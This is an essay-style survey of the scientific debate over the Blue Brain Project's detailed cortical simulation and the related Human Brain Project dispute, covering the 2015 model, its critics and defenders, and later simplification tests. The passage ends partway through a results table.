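# Scientific criticisms of the Blue Brain Project's detailed brain simulation

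## What Blue Brain set out to build and how it built it, 2005 to 2015

The Blue Brain Project was a Swiss research programme that tried to understand the brain by simulating pieces of it on a supercomputer, cell by cell, from laboratory measurements. It ran from 2005 to December 2024 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a technical university. Its founder, Henry Markram, was already known for his experiments on synapses, the contacts through which nerve cells (neurons) pass signals to one another. Felix Schürmann co-directed the project. Other neuroscientists criticised it for most of its duration, mainly because they doubted that a faithful copy of brain tissue would explain what the tissue does. Their doubts are also relevant to some people's hope that engineers could copy a brain to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual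 work that people can do.

Blue Brain is easy to confuse with the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that began in 2013. Markram also led that programme, until he lost the post because of a protest by hundreds of scientists. But detailed simulation was only one of the programme's many parts.

### Detail first

Markram (2006) set out the project's founding plan. EPFL's Brain Mind Institute and IBM had launched the project on 1 July 2005 around IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer. They meant to simulate mammalian brains with high biological accuracy and eventually to study how biological intelligence emerges. The first target was a neocortical column from a two-week-old rat. The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and a column is a small cylinder of that sheet. This one was about half a millimetre across and 1.5 millimetres tall, with some 10,000 neurons.

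Many network models at the time used point neurons, which have no shape and follow a few simple equations. Markram thought these models were useful for exploration but weak as evidence, because there are "always many ways to engineer a function". A network designed to produce a particular behaviour (the top-down approach) may succeed in a way that has nothing to do with how the brain does it. Markram wanted to work from the bottom up, by measuring the cells and synapses, putting them together, and watching what the whole does.

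Markram (2012), which argued for the Human Brain Project and presented Blue Brain as a predecessor, held that researchers could build a simulator without waiting for a theory of what the tissue computes. It compared the simulator to a scientific instrument that would "not require that all mysteries of the brain be unraveled first". Researchers would load in what they knew, run the model, compare the output with experiments, correct the data or the rules where the two disagreed, and then add more. Markram also argued that they would not have to measure every synapse. A growing brain follows rules about which cells form and how they connect, so a team that found those rules could use a computer to generate the rest.

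Fan and Markram later put the case more strongly in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (2019), arguing that the only way to understand all aspects of the brain is to reconstruct and simulate every kind of interaction in it, because no evidence shows that any kind is safe to ignore. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to simplify. But a lack of evidence that a detail can be ignored doesn't show that brain function depends on it, and Blue Brain's own models had to leave out many details.

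Markram publicly promised much more than a column. In his 2009 TED talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, he described the mission as building a realistic computer model of the human brain, which he said would help people understand themselves, reduce animal experiments and lead to treatments for mental disorders. He ended by saying that it was "not impossible to build a brain. We can do it within 10 years", and that if the team succeeded, it would send TED "a hologram to talk to you". A talking hologram would have to do what a person does, which is a far higher bar than simulating tissue with realistic electrical activity. The 2012 article scheduled a complete rodent brain for 2014 and a complete human brain for 2023.

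### A neuron as a set of equations

A neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane. Proteins called ion channels let charged atoms through, chiefly sodium and potassium, and many of these channels open or close as the voltage changes. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley turned this into mathematics in 1952, and Blue Brain's neurons use equations of the same type. For a small patch of membrane:

C dV/dt = −(sum of ionic currents) + input

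Here V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge needed to change V by one unit. Each ionic current has the form g × (V − E), where g is the conductance, which grows as more channels open, and E is the voltage at which that ion has no net flow. In Hodgkin and Huxley's sodium current, g equals a maximum conductance times m³h, where m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that change in response to the voltage, each with its own delay.

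That is enough to produce a spike, the brief pulse by which neurons signal. The input opens some sodium channels. Sodium flows in and raises V, which opens more sodium channels. Within about a millisecond, h falls and shuts off the sodium current, while potassium channels open and bring V back down.

A point neuron has one V for the whole cell, while a biophysically detailed neuron model keeps the cell's branching shape. The software cuts the branches into short compartments, applies the equation to each one, and adds a term for the current that flows in from each neighbouring compartment. That current is the difference between the two voltages divided by the resistance between them. The computer then advances all the voltages together in small time steps, which takes a lot of computing time. In the transcript of Noah Hutton's documentary about the project, Film Platform's *InSilico* (2024),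 the Blue Brain scientist Eilif Muller mentions an early large run in which four seconds of activity took eight hours to compute.

The equations were old and well tested, but the team did not know how many channels of each kind sit on each part of each cell, so it worked backwards from recordings. It injected current into real neurons and noted features of the response, such as the height, width and rate of the spikes. A search algorithm then looked for the channel densities that best reproduced those features in a simulated cell, adjusting up to 13 kinds of channel. The team copied the best set into other cells of the same type, tested them with stimuli not used in the fit, and kept the roughly 40 per cent that behaved like real neurons.

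### Building the 2015 model

The project published its main scientific statement, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, ten years after its launch. In it, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) described a block of somatosensory cortex, the area that handles touch, from a two-week-old rat. They called it a reconstruction because nobody had mapped such a block synapse by synapse, so they filled in the missing data with rules drawn from sparse measurements.

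The team began by classifying neurons. The laboratory had recorded from and stained more than 14,000 of them in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 were stained well enough for experts to classify by shape, and the team traced 1,009 into the computer. From these cells and published reports, the team identified 55 morphological types. The recordings showed 11 firing patterns, and combining shape with firing pattern gave 207 morpho-electrical types. Slicing cuts branches off, so a program regrew the missing ends in the digital cells. It then made extra copies of each cell with slightly different branch angles and lengths.

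Next the team chose a space to hold the cells, a six-sided prism about 2.1 millimetres tall with a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres. It was just wide enough that widening it further would add little to the density of dendrites (a neuron's receiving branches) at its centre. Published counts of neurons per cubic millimetre differed by a factor of two, and all were too low to account for the number of synapses, so the team counted again and got about 108,700. At that density, the prism holds about 31,000 neurons. About 87 per cent are excitatory, meaning they push their targets towards firing, and the rest are inhibitory. A program gave each position a cell of the right type whose branches reached the right layers.

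The wiring took the most guesswork. Once the cells stood in place, their axons (the output branches) came close enough to dendrites to touch at some 638 million points, far more than the number of synapses in real tissue. The algorithm pruned these contacts in three rounds:

1. It deleted contacts at random.
2. It deleted whole connections that consisted of too few contacts, because connected neurons usually share several synapses.
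3. It deleted further connections at random until two quantities matched measurements: the spacing of boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses sit, and the probability that two cells connect.

About 37 million synapses survived, or one contact in seventeen, and they formed about 8 million connections.

Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues (2015) reported in a companion paper, *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal*, that experimenters had characterised only around 1 per cent of the model's 1,941 kinds of connection between cell types. One check on the rest is the total number of synapses in the block. Markram and colleagues predicted 184 million, including those from fibres that enter from outside, and a separate electron-microscope study gave 182 million. The close match supports the total, but it can't show that the right cells connect to each other.

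By the same count, four-fifths of the block's synapses belong to those outside fibres. The team modelled only the ones from the thalamus, the relay that carries touch signals to the cortex. These make up about 1 per cent of the total, so the simulated block was largely isolated. To bring its neurons close to firing, the team injected a steady current into each cell.

Finally, the team had to give each synapse a strength and a pattern of response to rapid trains of spikes. The first simulated responses were systematically weaker than real ones. The team concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the strength of synapses, and raised the values about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones, until the responses matched. The simulated and measured responses correlated at 0.6 for ten kinds of connection that the team had not used to make this correction.

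### What the simulation did

The first result was that the simulated tissue's firing pattern depended on calcium. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with 2 millimoles of calcium per litre (2 mM), about twice the level in a living brain. At 2 mM the simulated tissue fired in synchronous bursts, roughly one a second. At about 1 mM the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly and out of step. Calcium makes synapses more likely to release their chemical signal, and a drop in calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. Going from 2 to 1.3 mM shifted the balance towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. The switch was sharp, occurring between 1.23 and 1.31 mM in reconstructions that used measurements from five different rats. The team then lowered the calcium in real slices, and the bursts again gave way to irregular firing. I don't expect critics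 to dismiss this result easily, because the simulation came before the experiment.

Markram and colleagues also compared the model with experiments on living animals and reported agreement "without parameter tuning". They simulated the flick of a single whisker by sending a pulse through 60 thalamic fibres. As in real rats, most neurons that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally responded first, but fewer cells reduced their firing than in the animals. In spontaneous activity, matching inhibition cancelled out strong shared excitation, which earlier theorists had shown to be possible. Groups of three neurons fired in precisely timed sequences that other researchers had seen in the cortex. Some neurons fired in step with the whole population and others fired independently of it, as in animals, though somewhat too many fired in step.

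"Without parameter tuning" is accurate in the narrow sense that the team did not adjust the model to fit these particular experiments. But it had already fitted channel densities and synaptic strengths at earlier stages, and it ran all the comparisons with living animals close to the switch between synchronous and irregular firing. The timed sequences appeared at 1.25 mM of calcium and vanished at 1.0 mM, which is within the range of 0.9 to 1.1 mM that the paper gives for living brains. The team inferred that real cortex works near the switch. A sceptic could answer that the team was still free to choose the calcium level.

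They acknowledged that the model had no glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), no blood vessels, no direct electrical junctions between neurons, and none of the chemicals that alter the state of whole regions. It also had no lasting plasticity. Synapses weakened or strengthened briefly during a train of spikes, but the circuit could not learn. It had no body and no task. According to the narration in Film Platform's transcript, a robotics team had been trying to connect the simulations to a virtual mouse that might one day navigate a maze, but progress was slow, and the project put its effort into the paper. The 2012 timetable had called for a complete rat brain a year earlier, but the block held about one six-thousandth of a rat brain's 200 million neurons.

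### The cat brain, and Seung's question

The earliest public fight over detail began later in 2009, after the TED talk, when the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of a cat brain built from much simpler neurons than Blue Brain's. Markram wrote to the chief technology officer of IBM, his own partner, and sent copies to reporters. He called the announcement "a scam - nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung reprinted part of the letter in a book, and Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* carries the excerpt.

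Seung agreed that Blue Brain's neurons were more faithful but thought the letter had backfired: "Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim it's like a brain." He thought this objection applied to Markram's equations as well as Modha's. Blue Brain, Seung wrote, lacked a well-defined criterion for success. A finished simulation of a human brain could face a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, but that test wouldn't show whether a half-built one was on the right track. On camera, he asked Hutton about the activity the project had shown him. If the simulation had produced some other pattern, Seung said, "How would you know that that was wrong or right?" Hutton admitted that he wouldn't. When Hutton asked Markram about Seung's criticism, Markram attributed the resistance to a change in scientific culture. He said older models only represented the brain, whereas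 "For us, this is biology."

Seung's more specific complaint was that Blue Brain connected neurons, with some probability, wherever their branches happened to meet, although researchers had already found real circuits that break this rule. The 2015 paper partly addressed this. Its pruning favours pairs of neurons with several contacts, and when Markram and colleagues repeated an analysis from a new electron-microscope study, their model showed a similar result, with more synapses per connection than chance meetings would produce.

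The paper also partly answered the question about right and wrong patterns. It reported checks of burst rates, response delays and correlations between cells, all of which a simulation can get wrong. But these are standards for tissue, and a model could meet every one without showing what the block of cortex is supposed to do for the rat.

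## The objection that simulation without theory explains nothing, 2012 to 2019

Neuroscientists got their first real chance to question Markram about the Human Brain Project on 20 January 2012, at a meeting of the Swiss Academy of Sciences in Bern. It was then one of six finalists for two European grants of about €1 billion each. Waldrop (2012), in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, described a barrage of hostile comments. Rodney Douglas, whose laboratory in Cape Town had first drawn Markram into neuroscience, said, "We need variance in neuroscience." Because so little was known about the brain, Douglas wanted as many people as possible trying as many ideas as possible, and he feared that one huge project would take the money they needed.

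Many of the critics in Bern talked about Blue Brain, because it was the only evidence of what Markram's method could do. Kevan Martin, who ran a Zurich institute with Douglas, pointed out in an email that the simulated piece of rat cortex had no input from sense organs, no output to the rest of the brain and almost no interesting behaviour. Others thought such a detailed model might be no easier to understand than the brain itself. Markram answered that his team was always adding capabilities. He said his plan was to "build unifying models", and that neuroscientists had no other plan for combining the 60,000 papers they published each year.

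### The open letter of July 2014

The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project in January 2013. The revolt came a year and a half later, after the project's three directors, including Markram, cut its section on cognitive neuroscience in the spring of 2014. Cognitive neuroscience studies how brains carry out tasks such as making decisions. Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, recalled that the directors forced the cut through despite opposition from nearly half the project. Destexhe was a founding member of the project and hosted the meeting where the vote took place. Stanislas Dehaene, who led the section, withdrew on 30 May, as Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* (2014) reported, but did not sign the protest that followed.

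Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva wrote the protest letter *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). It had 156 signatures when they sent it on 7 July. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* (2014) reported 379 the next afternoon, and the total eventually passed 800.

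The signatories' demands were mostly about procedure. A reprint accompanying Marcus (2014), in *The Trouble With Brain Science*, gives them in full. The signatories wanted independent experts to carry out the Commission's coming review, with their names and findings published and their recommendations binding, including on each subproject's funding. They also wanted some of the reviewers to stay on and help steer the programme. If the Commission couldn't arrange this, they wanted it to give the money to individual researchers through ordinary grants. If it did neither, they would refuse to apply for the partnering projects, which were supposed to supply about half the budget.

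The scientific complaints take up only a few lines. The signatories called the approach "overly narrow", said that it had narrowed further as laboratories left, and doubted that the programme could be the centre of European work on understanding the brain. They did not mention Blue Brain or use the word "simulation". On the day of publication, Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) remarked that the signatories' concerns about the mission were "not plainly stated". Mainen more or less explained why in *What's wrong with the Human Brain Project?* (2014), an interview with Neuroskeptic, when he said that the difficult part had been finding a statement that scientists with diverse views could all accept. His main complaint about governance was that the executive committee decided who got funding, including how much went to its own members, with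 no outside accountability.

The 800 signatures are good evidence that European neuroscientists distrusted the Human Brain Project, but much weaker evidence that they all thought detailed simulation was a mistake. Mainen also had a stake in the outcome. According to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer, Markram pointed out that Mainen belonged to a group that the directors had moved out of the programme's core. Pouget replied, "You don't get the support of 600 people if it's a one man crusade." Pouget had left in 2012, before he had any project funding to lose.

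### The argument from missing theory

The scientific case appeared in the interviews and articles around the letter. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Every simulation leaves something out, so its builders must decide which details matter.
2. Which details matter depends on the question. Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* (2015) gives the example of a drug that acts on chemical signals, which may call for simulated molecules, while a question about how networks produce thought may need nothing smaller than cells.
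3. Nobody has a theory of how networks of neurons produce cognition. The builders therefore can't know which details matter for it, or what result would count as explaining it.
4. So a simulation made without such a theory will not explain cognition, even if its electrical activity looks right.

Edvard Moser, who signed the letter and shared a Nobel Prize later that year, emphasized the third step most. He told Nautilus that to simulate even part of a brain, "one has to start with some hypothesis about how it works." Mainen argued that activity in a circuit has to be tied to something the animal does, and he thought the Human Brain Project had no realistic plan for doing that. Pouget thought simulations were useful but insufficient, and warned that Europe had funded "an IT project" in the belief that it was neuroscience. Matteo Carandini, another signatory, had argued in 2012 that the gap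 between circuits and behaviour is too large to bridge in one step. He wanted researchers to look for intermediate computations, simple operations that many brain areas repeat. If he is right, adding subcellular detail to a simulation will not reveal what the circuit computes.

*Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) was the fullest published critique. Both men had joined the programme early on. They argued that large models make sense when they are constrained by data and test precise hypotheses. But there was no detailed map of the brain's connections to guide the models, and "no formulated biological hypotheses for these simulations to test". After the experimental work was cut back, the Human Brain Project looked to them like a costly expansion of Blue Brain, with no new evidence that the method could produce fundamental insights.

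These critics made two different claims. The first was that the simulation was premature, a problem that a map of the brain's connections would help with. The second was that no amount of data would be enough, because copying a brain does not explain it. The four steps don't quite establish the second claim. Even if building a simulation is not the same as explaining a brain, a good simulation could still help someone look for the explanation. Biologists learn from living animals without having a theory of them first, and they could learn from a faithful simulation in the same way, with the added ability to record every cell and change any of them. Marcus, a psychologist who supported the letter, granted that no neuroscientist doubts such a simulation would eventually be tremendously useful. He also criticised the American BRAIN Initiative, which built tools for measuring brains rather than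 a simulation, for spending too little on theory.

Eve Marder, an adviser to the American initiative, responded to the point about usefulness by telling Nautilus that a model of this kind can't be faithful, because its builders have to estimate or make up many of the details. They end up with something "as complex as the biological system, but wrong". If she is right, the model is as hard to study as a brain, and what researchers find in it may not be true of brains.

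### Spaun, a model that starts from function

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo had published a large model of the opposite kind in *Science* in 2012. Spaun has about 2.5 million point neurons. Its designers first decided what each part of the system should represent and how it should transform that information, then calculated the connection strengths that would make groups of simple neurons carry out those transformations.

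Spaun receives 28-by-28-pixel images and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, counting, repeating a list of numbers and completing patterns like those in an intelligence test. When it repeats a list, it makes more mistakes in the middle than at either end, as people do. Its neurons are far cruder than Blue Brain's, but each part of the model has a stated job, so its designers can say what would count as that part failing.

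Markram's objection from 2006 applies to Spaun, because there are always many ways to engineer a function. Eliasmith's team chose the model's tasks and how its parts divide the work, and it can't learn an entirely new task. Its correct counting is therefore poor evidence that brains count the same way. Its mistakes, such as forgetting the middle of a list, are better evidence because nobody would design a machine to make them. Spaun is useful to the critics mainly because it shows that a large brain model can begin with a hypothesis about function, which Blue Brain's model of a block of cortex did not.

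### What the defenders replied

Markram first reacted publicly with despair, telling Scientific American that the project was being torn apart by scientists who "just want money for their next experiment". A few days later he conceded in Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) that the signatories had "some valid concerns". He also argued that every big science project provokes a rebellion. Biologists had once feared that the Human Genome Project would starve other research, he said, but molecular biologists were now the best-funded scientists in the world. His co-director Richard Frackowiak called the Human Brain Project "a CERN for the brain", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

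Frégnac and Laurent argued that neither comparison fit the Human Brain Project. The genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technological problems, and CERN's machines collect new data to test carefully constructed hypotheses. The genome comparison does show that early protest is a poor guide to whether a project will succeed. But a sequencing team knows when it has finished and can check a doubtful stretch of DNA by reading it again, while a team simulating a brain has nothing so simple to check against.

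Destexhe replied years later that detailed simulation of the human brain, which the critics had attacked, took perhaps 10 per cent of the programme's budget and effort. Most of the rest went on simpler models, databases, brain atlases, robotics and new kinds of computer chip. This is a fair correction to anyone who treats the two projects as one, but it is a weaker answer to the letter, whose signatories objected to what the directors had removed. Simulation could also set the direction for the rest with a tenth of the budget. The mediators who examined the dispute found that it still represented "much of the core" of the programme, as Nautilus reported.

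Destexhe also defended the bottom-up approach, which Mainen had criticised in Hutton's film using the image of a watch. Destexhe agreed that nobody can rebuild a watch without all its parts, and that many of a neuron's parts are unknown, but denied that this makes the approach wrong. He pointed out that physicists explain why matter is solid or liquid from the interactions of molecules, and that modellers have explained decision-making and different brain states from the interactions of neurons. But the brain models he cited use simplified neurons. They support the bottom-up approach, and if anything they count against the need for Blue Brain's level of detail.

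Markram meanwhile made a broader case for what he called simulation neuroscience. In his interview with Mackenzie, *The Markram Interviews Part One*, he responded to theorists' complaint that a model with so many adjustable parameters can be made to fit anything. He agreed that this was a danger for simplified models, whose parameters often correspond to nothing a biologist can measure. But he argued that a measured parameter is constrained, because it must lie within the range found in real brains and every other parameter in the model restricts it further. This is a good reply where measurements exist, but they did not exist for most of the 2015 model's connection types, so the team had to rely on rules. Markram also conceded that "One can't prove anything definitively in simulations", and expected final answers to come from experiments.

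Fan and Markram wrote that a dense reconstruction consistent with the experiments "in itself forms a unifying theory of brain structure and function". If so, Blue Brain was already building what the critics were asking for. But few of those critics would call such a reconstruction a theory. A theory normally lets people predict a system's behaviour from something simpler than the system, and a complete copy is no simpler.

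### Simulators as instruments

In the same year, Felix Schürmann, Blue Brain's other director, made a more modest argument with nine other modellers in *The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll et al., 2019). All ten took part in the Human Brain Project. They first distinguished three things that had been confused in the dispute. A model is a set of equations with all its numbers filled in, a simulator is the software that solves them, and a simulation is one run of a model in a simulator. Critics had asked which hypothesis the simulation was testing. Einevoll and colleagues replied that a simulator shouldn't contain a hypothesis about brain function, because it is meant for testing many of them.

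They explained this with Isaac Newton's work on gravity. Newton had two hypotheses, one about how masses attract each other and one about how a force changes an object's motion. Nobody could see from these alone what shape a planet's orbit should have, so Newton developed calculus to work it out, then compared the answer with astronomers' observations. If the orbits had come out wrong, he could have changed the hypotheses and kept the calculus. They argued that brain simulators should serve the same purpose as calculus, and that the only assumptions built into them are the well-tested equations for how a neuron combines its inputs and fires.

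A researcher would propose a candidate network, with its cell types, connections and synaptic strengths, as a hypothesis. The simulator would predict the single-cell spikes, the voltage in the surrounding tissue and the scalp signal that instruments should record from such a network. Researchers would reject candidates that matched the recordings badly. Several would probably remain, and new experiments would narrow them down. The candidates can come from theory. One long-standing theory is that the brain builds up a picture of the world by detecting features and passing them forward. A rival theory, predictive coding, is that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors. Modellers could turn each theory into a network and look for an experiment for which the two networks predict different results.

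Einevoll and colleagues also described a use for simulation that needs no theory of cognition. Experimenters rely on software to work out, for example, which cell produced each spike recorded by an electrode. They can check the software on simulated recordings, for which they know the right answer. They rarely know it for recordings from living tissue. Other researchers had already checked software this way, which counts against the view that simulation without theory is useless.

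This answers Moser's objection as far as simulators go, since nobody needs a theory of the brain to write software that solves equations for neurons. But most critics objected to spending years and a great deal of money on one enormous model, not to the software; NEURON and NEST, two of the simulators in question, were already more than 25 years old. Einevoll and colleagues claimed much less for such models than Markram had. They wrote that, given the missing data, the first large models could be "nothing more than plausible skeleton models" from which to explore further. They didn't think anyone would understand the brain just by collecting data and putting it into a big simulator, a position that Frégnac and Laurent could have accepted, along with most of the paper's other views on large models. They also denied that more biological detail by itself makes a model more realistic, and wanted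 simulators at three levels: detailed neurons, point neurons, and whole populations described by their average firing rate.

The comparison with Newton is also weaker than it looks. He had only a few hypotheses, so he would have known where to look for the error if a predicted orbit had been wrong. A network with thousands of uncertain parameters can fail for thousands of reasons, and it can also produce correct results for the wrong reasons.

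Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, has called the case for detailed simulation circular. Under Blue Brain's original plan, the team would build the model to find out how the brain works, but it already needed to know a good deal about how the brain works to choose what went into the model and to recognise a right answer. Repeated testing is a reasonable way out if there is something outside the model to test against, as there is for electrical activity. For function, however, Einevoll and colleagues conceded that researchers could not yet settle which features of the activity a model should reproduce, partly because researchers disagree about how neurons carry information. In 2019 they suggested that one criterion might someday be whether a robot controlled by the model behaves realistically, which would meet Mainen's demand.

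### Mediation, and a different kind of big project

The letter soon had practical effects. The programme's board of directors launched a mediation in October 2014 under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, according to the programme's own presentation to funders, Human Brain Project (2015). Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the board voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-man executive committee. Markram lost his place in the leadership.

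The mediation committee published a 53-page report in March. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) reported that all but two of its 27 scientists sided with the critics almost point by point. They found that Markram belonged to all the advisory boards while also reporting to them, and that board members had funded their own projects. They blamed the programme for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that they also wanted the directors to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals. However, committee member Peter Dayan was not a neutral outsider. He had signed the letter, and said of the simulation, "We all think it's a scientifically misguided endeavor."

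The critics who wrote to the Commission about the Human Brain Project succeeded in reforming it. The project brought cognitive neuroscience back, broadened its leadership and dropped the aim of simulating a whole human brain cell by cell. According to Destexhe, it also separated from Blue Brain, as the European Union had asked. Markram continued Blue Brain's detailed simulations in Switzerland with Swiss funding.

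In 2016, Mainen and Pouget proposed an alternative in *Nature*, *A better way to crack the brain*, written with Michael Häusser of University College London, another signatory. They argued for collaborations that start small and grow from the researchers' shared interests, with theorists and experimenters working together on one problem. This led to the International Brain Laboratory, whose member laboratories agreed to train mice on the same task, with the same equipment, and pool the data.

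In that task, a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel to bring the patch to the centre. If it turns the wheel correctly, it gets a drop of sugar water or plain water, depending on the laboratory's protocol.

 

Sometimes the patch is faint or invisible. In long stretches of trials, it appears on one side 80 per cent of the time, so a mouse that keeps track of recent trials can guess well when it can't see the patch. The designers built the experiment around the hypothesis that brains combine what they sense with what they expect.

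The collaboration published its main results in 2025 in the *Nature* paper *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. Twelve laboratories had recorded 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, using 699 insertions of thin silicon probes that reached 279 brain areas. Signals about the patch appeared briefly in the visual areas and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also carried signals about the choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. A companion paper reported traces of the mouse's expectation at many levels, from early visual areas to those that control movement.

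The recordings provide the link between activity and function that Mainen had found missing from the Human Brain Project, since every one comes from an animal doing a known task. But the collaborators recorded only a few places in any one mouse at a time, so they had to assemble the map from many animals. Only about 75,000 of the neurons passed their strictest test for being a single, cleanly separated cell. The recordings show where a signal is present but not whether the mouse needs it there, which is hard to work out because movement signals appear nearly everywhere. The map covers one task in one species, and researchers have not yet agreed on a theory of how the mouse decides.

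## Whether the biological detail matters, 2015 to 2026

Most critics of detailed simulation asked what it could explain about cognition. A narrower question was how much detail Blue Brain needed just to reproduce the electrical activity of the cortex, which researchers could test by removing details from a model and seeing what changed.

### An imitation game for brain tissue

Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle proposed such a test in "A Biological Imitation Game", a commentary that *Cell* published alongside Blue Brain's 2015 paper. Koch and Buice (2015) called the reconstruction the most complete simulation of a piece of excitable brain matter to date. They adapted Turing's test, with brain tissue in place of the person. A trained observer tries to distinguish responses recorded from living tissue from computed responses to the same input.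 They argued that modellers should add a mechanism only if such an observer could detect its effect on a chosen set of measurements.

The biologist Deric Bownds reprinted long extracts from Koch and Buice in a blog post, *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?* (Bownds, 2015). In them, Koch and Buice complained that Markram and colleagues claimed to have pointed to the minimal data needed to model cortex, but gave no rigorous argument for their level of detail. The model treated the current through each kind of ion channel as a smooth average. Blue Brain could have used more detail, by simulating thousands of single channels that open and close at random, or less, by removing the active channels from the dendrites. Koch and Buice presumed that the team had avoided the finer level because of the computing it required and a hunch that it was unlikely to matter. They argued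 that if an observer can't tell tissue from model by firing rates, molecular detail is irrelevant to explaining that activity. They thought that understanding a phenomenon requires working out which mechanisms contribute to it.

This objection is milder than Moser's or Mainen's because it can be answered by experiments on the model, without a theory of cognition, though someone must still decide what to measure. Koch and Buice compared brain simulation with weather forecasting, which is about as complex but has a definite question to answer, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. They thought Blue Brain had built "an impressive initial scaffold" for asking questions of that kind about brains. Bownds, however, called the project a waste of money because its simulated synapses stayed fixed, whereas real ones keep growing and retracting.

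### The same voltage from different inputs

Yves Frégnac, who had criticised the Human Brain Project with Laurent in 2014, thought an observer who saw only spikes would be too easily misled. In *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), he cited recordings from living animals showing that different combinations of excitation and inhibition can produce the same spikes. A spike recording also cannot show whether a silent neuron is at rest or whether strong inhibition is cancelling its input.

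This is an example of degeneracy, the fact that many different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. An invented neuron illustrates the problem. When its voltage is steady, the currents through its membrane add up to zero, which gives

V = (g_L E_L + g_e E_e + g_i E_i) / (g_L + g_e + g_i)

Here g and E have the same meaning as in the equation for Blue Brain's neurons, and L, e and i stand for leak, excitation and inhibition. Suppose the leak has a conductance of 10 nanosiemens (nS) and pulls the voltage towards −70 millivolts (mV), while excitation pulls it towards 0 mV and inhibition towards −80 mV.

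- With 1.67 nS of excitation and no inhibition, V = −700 / 11.67, or about −60 mV.
- With 8.33 nS of excitation and 20 nS of inhibition, V = −2300 / 38.33, which is also about −60 mV.

Measuring only the voltage can't distinguish these two states. But another 1 nS of excitation raises the voltage by 4.7 mV in the first state and by only 1.5 mV in the second, because in the second state the membrane is already leaking current through many more open channels. A modeller who matched the voltage with the wrong mixture would therefore mispredict the cell's response to the next input.

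The example also suggests a remedy, which is to let the observer measure conductances or disturb the cell. Koch and Buice's test allows this because it doesn't specify which measurements to use. Frégnac concluded that modellers need to constrain their parameters at several levels at once, and thought such modelling was still in its infancy. He agreed with Koch and Buice that much of Blue Brain's detail was probably irrelevant to some of its main results. He noted that some of the parameters controlling the simulated tissue's excitability come from much simpler empirical models of how synapses release their chemical signal.

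Viktor Jirsa, who led one of the Human Brain Project's three science work packages, replied to the argument from degeneracy in the same journal with *Say What Was Not Said* (2021). He accepted that degeneracy rules out a single best set of parameters. He argued that healthy brains occupy a range of settings, in which a change to one parameter can offset a change to another, and that the same structural damage may have dramatic effects in one brain and be harmless in another. He concluded that degeneracy is "not a showstopper" for the bottom-up approach, and that models need it because it helps explain how brains withstand injury.

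Jirsa's answer works for a team that builds many versions of a model and reports which results hold across them. Blue Brain did this to some extent in 2015, when it found the calcium switch in reconstructions based on five different rats. His answer is less help to a team that builds one large model and cites its realistic activity as evidence that the parts are right. Jirsa was unimpressed by one such piece of evidence, the waves of activity that travel across the simulated tissue, and wrote that most theorists could predict them with pencil and paper. Frégnac noted that such waves appear in large models whatever their level of detail.

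### Taking the branches away

Blue Brain soon tested its own circuit in much the way Koch and Buice had asked. In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (2016), Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues, including Markram, replaced all 31,346 detailed neurons of the 2015 block with point neurons and reran the earlier experiments.

They could not simply delete the branches, because a signal from a distant synapse weakens and spreads out in time on its way to the cell body. So they moved each synapse to the cell body and passed its current through a filter:

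τ di_soma/dt = −i_soma + w i_syn

Here i_syn is the current at the original synapse, i_soma is the current that reaches the cell body, w sets how much of the signal remains, and τ sets how much it is spread out over time. To find w and τ, the team kept the rest of the simulated network active and compared the responses to a test synapse activated first on the branch and then at the cell body. For the farthest synapses on one type of large layer 5 cell, the filter had to remove more than 90 per cent of the signal and spread it over as much as 35 milliseconds.

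Next they fitted a point neuron with 14 adjustable parameters to each detailed cell, using 180 seconds of simulated activity for the fit and another 60 to check it. The fit failed for 6,412 cells, about a fifth, and the team gave each of these a successful model from another cell of the same type.

| Measure | Result in the point-neuron circuit |
|---|---|
| Switch from irregular firing to bursts as calcium rises | Kept, at nearly the same calcium level |
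| Timing of responses to a simulated whisker flick | Largely kept |
| Peak response at the centre of the block | About 25 per cent weaker |
| Spread of the response to the edge | Much reduced |
| Precisely timed firing by groups of three neurons | Present but much rarer |
| Distance over which shared activity fades | 176 micrometres, against 284 in the detailed circuit |

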